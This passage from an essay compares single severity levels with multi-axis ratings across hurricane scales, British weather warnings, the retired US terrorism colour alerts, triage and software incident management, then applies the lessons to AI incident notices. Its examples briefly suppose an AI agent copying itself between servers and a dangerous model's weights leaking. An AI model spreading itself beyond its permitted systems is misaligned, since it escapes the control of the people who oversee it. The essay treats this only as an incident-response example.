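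Four of the five researchers had helped design the new scale, but the journal accepted their predictions and methods before they collected the data. The more serious limit is that the participants answered questions about a fictional town, so nobody had to pay for a hotel, leave a pet, drive through traffic or watch a neighbour stay put. The experiment is decent evidence that many people can use three ratings and a total when they read at their own pace, but much weaker evidence about how many would evacuate.

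Jennifer Collins, who worked on the scale and the experiment, told the Florida broadcaster WUSF (2025) that the scale would have made Hurricane Ian a category 6. Ian reached Florida in 2022 as a category 4 on the official American scale. The official scale still covered only wind in June 2026, when the Houston meteorologist Yanez argued for updating it in *Should hurricanes be rated differently?* (2026).

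### Weather warnings with more than a colour

The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, combines two axes into one colour. Forecasters judge how likely severe weather is and how much damage it could do, then look up yellow, amber or red on a grid. Most people see only the colour, and amber can mean either a probable storm with moderate effects or an improbable one with severe effects.

Taylor, Summers and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, tested how people respond to seeing both axes. They divided 550 residents of London and of Yorkshire and the Humber into three groups. The first group saw only the colour of a wind warning, the second also read a description of its likelihood and impact, and the third got the description and the grid.

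Participants who had the details reacted most strongly to red warnings, followed by amber warnings of a likely, moderate storm. Amber warnings of an unlikely, severe storm came last on every measure: perceived likelihood, severity, concern, trust in the warning and intention to act. People even judged the severe storm to be less severe than the moderate one, although the warning listed its impact as higher.

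The low likelihood seems to have affected people's view of the damage, much as one vivid fact can influence a rater's scores on every axis. This is a problem for anyone who expects readers to consider each rating separately. Forecasters who publish both likelihood and damage give people a more accurate picture but may leave them less prepared for a rare disaster. With the colour alone, though, people cannot tell whether an amber warning means a moderate storm, which might call for postponing a journey, or a severe one, which could mean staying indoors for a long time.

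Other studies found that better understanding did not always lead to better decisions. In an experiment by Mu and colleagues, which Taylor and colleagues describe, people who saw the grid understood and trusted warnings more than people who saw only a colour, but scored no better when deciding whether to pay for protection. Potter, Kreft and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions*, surveyed 1,364 people in New Zealand about a hypothetical storm. Half received a warning about its likely effects and half one based on wind speed. The warning about effects increased concern and understanding of what could happen, but not the level of action people intended to take.

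A higher level on a single scale may not make people more likely to act. After a windstorm in Britain in 2017, people in areas under an amber warning reported similar behaviour to people under a yellow one, although they thought their risk was higher than the yellow group did. Some people may have misread their local colour on the map, which would have made any difference harder to detect. Even so, the finding makes it hard to argue that a single level's effect on behaviour justifies the loss of detail.

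### Why the United States abandoned its terrorism colours

In March 2002, the US government created the Homeland Security Advisory System to warn officials and the public about the risk of a terrorist attack. It rated the risk as one of five colours, from green to red. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set one level for the whole country, and sometimes also assessed particular regions and industries.

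The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, asked agencies and states about three periods in 2003 and early 2004 when the national level rose to orange. GAO's *Communication Protocols and Risk Communication Principles* (2004) reports their answers. The table covers the last of the three periods, when DHS shared the most information. "States" includes territories and the District of Columbia.

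| Type of information | Agencies that received it (of 25) | Agencies that said it would have helped (of 25) | States that received it (of 42) | States that said it would have helped (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region or industry under threat | 9 | 23 | 22 | 34 |
| Particular site or event under threat | 8 | 23 | 15 | 34 |
| Timing | 8 | 24 | 17 | 32 |
| Measures to prevent an attack | 7 | 21 | 23 | 27 |
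| Measures to respond to one | 6 | 19 | 10 | 29 |

The missing details affected how agencies used their resources. One federal agency increased security at all its facilities instead of concentrating on the ones under threat. Another kept its extra measures in place for a week after the national level fell, at additional cost, because DHS had not told it whether Washington would stay on alert. Most agencies already operated at high security and added few new measures when the colour changed.

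These professionals wanted more axes and could have handled a table of details. But a government may withhold such details from a public terrorism warning, because naming the target can lead attackers to choose another one, and officials often don't know the target.

By 2009, the colour-coded system seemed to be working better for professionals than for the public. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), a task force found that it worked "reasonably well" for first responders, though only with constant effort by them and the department. This is almost the reverse of the usual argument for a single number, which is that it suits the public. Responders could use a colour because they had other ways to find out what it meant, which most of the public lacked.

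*Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (Government Executive, 2009) quotes the task force's report, which found indifference to the alert system at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. Members split evenly over whether to keep colours or any other levels. They agreed that, if levels stayed, the system needed substantial reform, including fewer levels, warnings aimed at specific places or industries, and steps people could take. They also noticed that the level tended to rise and that there was no clear procedure for lowering it.

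The color-coded alert had stayed at orange for aviation and yellow for everyone else for nearly five years when Janet Napolitano, the homeland security secretary, scrapped it in April 2011, according to The Washington Times (2011). She said it had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics."

The replacement still used two labels, "elevated" and "imminent", but no longer relied on labels alone. The Department of Homeland Security's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011) says each alert would summarise the threat, describe what the government was doing, recommend steps for the public and give an end date. Officials would issue an alert only when they had information about a specific or credible threat.

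This fixed the permanent orange alert, but a Stanford University thesis described the new system as "silent since its inception" and judged neither system effective (Grossman, 2015). In December 2015 the department added a third category, the bulletin, for more general concerns. *US Adds 'Bulletin' Category To Terror Alert System* (CBS News, 2015) reports that officials had considered issuing an alert earlier that year but lacked enough specific information to meet the threshold. There may have been few threats that justified an alert, so the lack of alerts does not prove that the new design failed. But a scheme that requires specific information for an alert also needs some way to warn people before that information is known.

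### Professionals under pressure

Hospital triage looks like a good precedent for giving busy professionals one number. Nurses in American emergency departments commonly assign each arriving patient a level from 1 to 5 on the Emergency Severity Index. Waiting patients have to be ranked by priority, and a single level does this quickly.

The nurse reaches that level by answering a few questions, though. Does the patient need a life-saving intervention immediately? If not, would it be dangerous to wait? For most of the remaining patients, the level depends on how many kinds of tests and treatment they will probably need, so the lower part of this severity index measures expected work as much as harm. The index is closer to a decision tree than to an overall impression of how ill someone is.

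The software engineer Dan Slimmon made a similar distinction in 2025 for teams that repair failing computer systems. He argued that responders need to know how complex the response will be and cannot learn this from a severity level. His model comes from American emergency management. *Incident Typing*, from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes five types of incident, with Type 1 the most complex. The type depends partly on the size of the command structure, the number of resources in use and how long the response will probably last.

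An incident can easily be severe but simple to fix, or the reverse. The wrong tax deadline reached four million people, but an engineer could correct it by changing one line of text. An agent that copies itself between servers may have harmed nobody so far but still need a large team for a week. A manager who assigned staff according to the damage done would overstaff the first incident and understaff the second.

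Slimmon's alternative is also a single scale, so it doesn't support using separate axes. It rates the work an incident requires instead of the harm it causes. That suits the person organising the response, but it would be of little use to a regulator or a victim. Responders also may not know how complex a problem is until they have spent some time on it.

The software company Honeycomb found that an incident's complexity also differs from team to team. Engineers may have to work harder on a dangerous fault that no customer has noticed than on a worse outage they can end by restoring the previous version. Customer support staff care how many users are affected and whether the product still works. For managers, a long response with many participants can be harder than two intense hours with a few specialists. For these reasons, Honeycomb replaced its severity levels with types of incident.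 Its account, published on its own blog, describes one company's experience and is not a controlled comparison.

Other companies find a single level useful. Dropbox's *Lessons learned in incident management* describes levels from 0 to 3, with 0 the most critical. Any employee can declare an incident without first filling in a profile. Declaring one automatically assigns someone to manage the response and someone to lead the technical investigation, and opens channels for them to talk.

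But much of that benefit comes from the declaration rather than from the choice among four levels. Dropbox also adds a business manager when an incident affects customers, so it combines a severity level with at least one separate yes-or-no question.

Engineers also sometimes declare a higher severity level than they can justify because it brings in more help, according to *What does the term severity mean* by Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy that studies software incidents. They think it is better to overstate a problem and correct the record later. That may be a good way to run an emergency, but statistics compiled from those first ratings will overcount severe incidents. A separate button for requesting help would remove this reason to exaggerate. The same source notes that a severity level is a handy shorthand for lawyers, publicists and support staff who do not know the technical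 terms, so a company might reasonably keep one for them.

All of this evidence comes from people describing how they work. It shows that teams want different things from a rating, but it doesn't show whether a team with a severity profile would contain a problem faster than a team with a single level.

### What carries over to AI incidents

The lesson from the terrorism colours probably transfers best, because it has little to do with any particular hazard. A notice that an AI incident is "level 4" would leave most people unsure which product was involved, whether it affected them and what to do, as an orange alert did. Someone who used the faulty tax app needs to know the right deadline and how to claim a refund, and neither a single level nor five ratings would provide that.

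The British finding about unlikely storms may also apply to AI incidents. If a company reports that a dangerous model's weights could have leaked but probably didn't, some readers may treat the potential harm itself as minor. A register that publishes likelihood and harm separately should check whether people understand them separately. The public will probably also turn any level into a personal rule, as coastal residents did with category 3, even if the scheme's designers didn't intend one.

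The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to AI incidents. Many people know what a flooded house looks like, but few can picture an AI agent with a containment rating of 4. Readers of AI incident notices may need a label more than people facing a hurricane do, because the raw facts mean less to them, or they may ignore the labels because nothing in their experience gives the labels meaning. Hurricane warnings also come before the event, when people have an obvious choice to leave or stay, while AI incident notices often come afterwards, when the right response for many readers is to do nothing.

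An experiment could settle some of this by giving people the same incident reports in different formats. One group would see only the facts, and four others would see the facts with an overall level, a severity profile, both, or a recommended action. Each report's level and ratings would have to be the same wherever they appeared. Otherwise the effect of the extra ratings could be confused with the effect of a higher total, as it was for Phi. The reports should include pairs with the same level that need different responses. An independent panel would decide the right response to each report in advance, and the researchers would measure how often people chose it, rather than how worried they felt. They could also ask again a week later to test the claim that people remember a level better than a profile.

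This is quite feasible with the public. If 60% of people chose the right response with one format and 70% with another, a comparison would need roughly 350 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Five groups of that size would total less than half the hurricane sample. Hundreds of engineers with experience of AI incidents would be much harder to find, so each would have to handle several cases, with a time limit and incomplete information that changes as they work. Companies that already run practice incidents could do this by varying what the first alert contains between drills and timing how long each team takes to cut off the agent.
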